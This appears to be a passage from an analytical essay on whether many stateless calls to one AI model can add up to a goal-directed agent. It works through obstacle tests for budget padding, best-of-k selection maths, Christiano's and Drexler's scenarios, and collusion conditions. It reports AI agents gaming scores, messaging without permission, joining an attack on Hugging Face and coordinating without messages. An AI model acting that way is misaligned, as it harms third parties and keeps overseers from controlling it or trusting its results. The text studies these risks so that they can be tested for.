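The builder could test for this by having the model budget for repeating each of 10,000 finished tasks. For each task, the builder gives the model the real hours and asks for separate labour and delay figures. For a random half of the tasks, the builder also tells the model that the form will cut the labour figure to the real hours. A habit of allowing too much for delays would affect both halves equally, whereas a model aiming for a large budget would allow more for delays when the labour figure is capped. If the delay figures have a standard deviation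 of one hour, the difference between the halves has a standard error of 0.02 hours, so a shift of three minutes would be 2.5 standard errors from zero.

The prompts include the real hours because otherwise a model that aims only at accuracy could fail the test by overestimating a task and using the delay field to keep the budget at the level it thought was right. The prompts also have to mention the ceiling. If the form cut the figures silently, a separate call could not respond to the cut even if the model had a goal, so finding no shift would not show whether it had one.

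A shift would not be conclusive either, because training might have left the model with a habit of entering spare hours as delays. The builder could then cap the delay field too and check whether the extra hours appear elsewhere, such as in additional site visits. Each new place they appear makes a fixed habit a less likely explanation.

### A thousand choices

In this test, the builder uses whatever each call returns, but many scaffolds generate several candidates at each step and keep one. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps and the cost of each candidate follows a bell curve. We can measure cost in units of that curve's standard deviation.

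| How the scaffold gets each output | Average total after 1,000 steps | Scatter of the total |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate, no bias | 0 | 32 |
| One candidate, bias of 0.05 | 50 | 32 |
| Best of four, same criterion at every step | 1,029 | 22 |
| Best of four, criterion's sign random at every step | 0 | 39 |

The highest of four draws from a bell curve is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so 1,000 such choices move the total by about 1,030. This is about twenty times as far as the bias moves it, but selection has this effect only if the criterion stays the same. If the criterion randomly favours high cost at some steps and low cost at others, the choices cancel on average. The scatter of the total still rises from 32 to 39, because each choice tends to be further from zero than an ordinary candidate.

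The criterion can stay the same because it is in the judging model's weights. For example, some judges favour outputs like their own. Suppose a judge's scores mostly reflect quality but have a correlation of 0.05 with cost. The candidates it picks are then 0.05 × 1.03 standard deviations more expensive than average, and the total rises by 51. This barely detectable preference has the same effect as a bias of 0.05 in the author. With a correlation of 0.3, the total rises by 309. The effect also grows with the number of candidates the judge can choose from. The best of 100 is 2.51 standard deviations above average, so a correlation of 0.3 would raise the total by about 750.

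Selection can also partly compensate for an obstacle, even if no call makes a plan. Suppose the judge picks the candidate with the largest budget, and that labour and delays vary independently by equal amounts. Picking the best of four raises each figure by 0.73 standard deviations on average. If the form then fixes the labour figure, the choice depends only on delays, which rise by 1.03 standard deviations instead of 0.73. The extra 0.30 makes up for 41% of the lost increase in labour. A plain bias would make up for none of it, and a capable planner might make up for all of it.

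In the builder's test, this system would look as if it had a goal. To find out whether the judge is responsible, the builder could repeat the test with a random candidate at each step instead of the judge's choice. The judge can also choose only from the candidates it receives, so if none of the four splits a task in two, it can't take that approach, whereas a planner could come up with it.

### How much selection a thousand steps contain

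The strength of selection can also be measured without reference to cost, by how far the selected outputs diverge from the model's ordinary ones. Rank the possible outputs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). An ordinary output is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of k outputs ranks below u only if all k do, which has probability uᵏ, so its probability density is k·uᵏ⁻¹. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

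divergence = log k + (k − 1) × (average of log u) = log k − (k − 1)/k

because log u averages −1/k for the best of k. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. For k = 4, the formula gives 0.64 nats per step. The divergences of independent steps add up, so 1,000 steps come to about 640 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which several papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Choosing the best of four candidates gives the worse output only when all four are the worse one, which happens one time in sixteen. The true divergence is 0.46 nats, and it never exceeds 0.69 with any number of candidates, while the formula grows without limit. The formula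 is nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the candidates, as with long texts. With short outputs, such as Claude's simulated votes, there may be few distinct candidates to select from.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same bound, along with bounds for other measures of divergence. One of these implies that choosing the best of k never makes an output more than k times as likely as before. Choosing the best of four therefore at most quadruples the expected harm from one step, which is the same limit as for a quantilizer that draws from the top quarter. As in the repeated number games, the limit gives much less protection when the harm depends on many steps together. MIRI's example of an accidental stock market crash would be such a case if the crash took a thousand trades that all pushed prices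 the same way.

A total of 640 nats does not by itself mean strong pressure on one proxy. As in the number games, the divergence does not depend on which way the criterion points at each step. Most of the selection may also be for something other than the proxy. Shifting a bell curve by d standard deviations produces a divergence of d²/2 nats. For the judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.05 with cost, this gives only about 1.3 nats of pressure on cost over the whole job. The rest of the selection is mostly for quality.

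How the choices are arranged also makes a large difference. The scaffold could use the same 4,000 calls to produce four complete jobs and keep the one with the highest total, but that would raise the total by only 33, with a divergence of at most 0.64 nats. Reaching 1,030 this way would take roughly 10²³² complete jobs, because that total is almost 33 standard deviations from the average for ordinary jobs.

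Extremal Goodhart describes this situation, in which mild choices together produce a result far outside the range where anyone has checked the proxy. A plain bias of 0.05 over 1,000 steps leaves the total 1.6 standard deviations from the average, a level that about 6% of unbiased jobs reach by chance. The bias would need over 400,000 steps to move the total as far outside the ordinary range as selection does in 1,000.

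### Correlated failure without a plan

Many AI systems could do serious damage together without a common plan. *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes two ways this might happen. In the first, organizations use AI to improve whatever they can easily measure. A police force, for example, might reduce the number of reported crimes by suppressing complaints instead of preventing crimes. People correct such problems for a while, but eventually their corrections meet resistance from "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals".

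Drift alone would not produce this outcome. If the police force's systems simply recorded 5% too few crimes, auditors could estimate the error from a sample and correct the totals, and nothing would counteract the correction. Organizations counteract corrections when they keep selecting whatever scores best, because once a correction removes one way of getting a good score, they end up selecting another.

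In the second scenario, training produces systems that seek influence. They behave well while that gains them influence, and stop when a war or a disaster has left people unable to regain control. Such systems have goals in the full sense, because they change their behaviour when their circumstances change. Christiano does not discuss copies of one model in either scenario, so the essay is not evidence that identical weights would be enough to cause either one.

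The second scenario also includes a cascade of breakdowns. A shock makes a few systems fail, and their failure puts other systems in conditions unlike those they were trained for. Shared weights could make this cascade worse even if the systems had no goal. Suppose 100 hospitals use AI to order supplies, and each system fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that half of the systems fail on the same day is negligible. If all the systems run on the same weights and the same unfamiliar shortage causes every failure, all 100 fail together on 1% of days. The average is one failure a day in both cases, but in the second, on the days when the systems fail, no hospital has a working system and can help the others.

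This could happen even if the systems had no bias on ordinary days. But identical weights produce simultaneous failures only if the shock changes every system's context in a similar way and the resulting errors are consistent. If failures are as incoherent as Hägele and colleagues expect, some hospitals would avoid the failure. This kind of failure is also easier to end than one caused by influence-seeking systems, because the ordering systems would not resist if staff took over.

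### Whether the weights are the agent

In the hospital example, we treated the copies as separate systems. The essay about the aspen grove questions whether this is the right way to count them. A person's body, mind and motives normally go together, so we rarely have to ask which of them is the individual. With AI, the individual might be a single conversation, the weights, a character that the model plays, or a whole family of models. The essay doesn't choose one and recommends checking whether a safety argument still holds under each.

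One of the essay's examples is a person who holds a toothpick in each hand and makes the hands fence. A real fight is difficult because the same brain controls both hands, and using one copy of a model to check another might fail for a similar reason. The essay also suggests that copies could coordinate without exchanging messages. If a copy expects others like it to make the same choice, it can treat its own choice as evidence of theirs and act on that.

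The builder can adapt the obstacle test to look for this kind of coordination. The builder assigns each half of a budget to a separate call, with neither call able to read the other's output, and puts a ceiling on the first half only. The second call's prompt mentions the ceiling. If the second call raises its half to make up for the loss, the two calls are acting like parts of one agent, at least in this job. If its figures stay the same, the calls share at most a bias. The builder would also have to try a different model for the second half, because if that model compensated just as much, identical weights would not be the explanation.

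The essay's historical comparison is less helpful for the claim about fixed weights. In its example, European colonizers reshaped whole continents without a single plan because they had similar assumptions and economic incentives. But each colonizer had goals and could work around obstacles. Their history shows that many individual goals can add up to a result nobody planned as a whole, but not that calls without goals can do the same.

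A shared bias makes the weights a useful unit for explaining errors, but that is not enough to make them an agent. In a job where a judge selects among candidates, the scaffold and its calls together get around obstacles. In a long conversation, the model and its transcript may do so together.

### Small tasks and stateless services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that a system built from many AI services doesn't have to be an agent, however capable the services are. A translation model, for example, can draw on broad knowledge of the world, but its task ends when it has translated the text. Services can also compete or criticize each other's work, and there is no standard way to combine their preferences into one. A service that works as a fixed function can't negotiate with another service or adapt its behaviour to another's purpose.

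A call that receives no information about an obstacle can't find a way around it, which is a good reason not to assume that a thousand small calls add up to a planner. But a shared bias doesn't depend on such information, so 10,000 complaints translated in separate calls could all come out slightly milder than the originals.

Drexler uses the word "tropism", which usually refers to a plant's growth towards light or water, for tendencies of a whole system that do not come from a will. One of his examples is the global economy, which tends to acquire resources although no one directs it as a whole. The word describes a drift well, but the economy can also get around obstacles. If a mine closes, prices rise and other mines expand. Competition among companies gets around the closure much as a judge does when it selects among budgets. A tropism in this sense can therefore pass a simple obstacle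 test without a central plan.

He also argues that strong optimization can make a system safer. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers because its designers removed everything that would slow it down. Likewise, optimizing an AI system for a limited task tends to remove unrelated abilities, provided that the criterion penalizes unwanted side effects. The judge that slightly prefers expensive candidates rewards an unwanted side effect instead, so stronger selection makes the result worse.

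Drexler lists conditions that make it easier or harder for AI systems to collude in deceiving people. Most of the conditions that hinder collusion do little against a shared bias that adds up across many calls.

| Change to the system | Collusion, according to Drexler | A bias that adds up over separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| More actors | Harder | Grows with the number of calls |
| More diverse actors | Harder | Shrinks if their biases differ |
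| Single decisions that others can't observe | Harder | Stays the same |
| Less common knowledge of the situation | Harder | Stays the same |

A job split into separate calls to one model has many actors and no memory, but it lacks diversity. Drexler recommends using varied systems to propose answers and varied critics to check them. Stateless calls that all use the same weights provide part of the protection against collusion but none against a shared bias.

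He concedes that services can combine into an agent and that agent-like behaviour could emerge without anyone intending it. Messages make this easier because they let one call respond to an obstacle another has met. An incident in July 2026 involved both messages and largely identical weights. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that had been communicating without permission joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on one research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for another way to get a passing score, as a system with a goal would. They also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The incident therefore doesn't show what effect the shared weights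 would have had alone.
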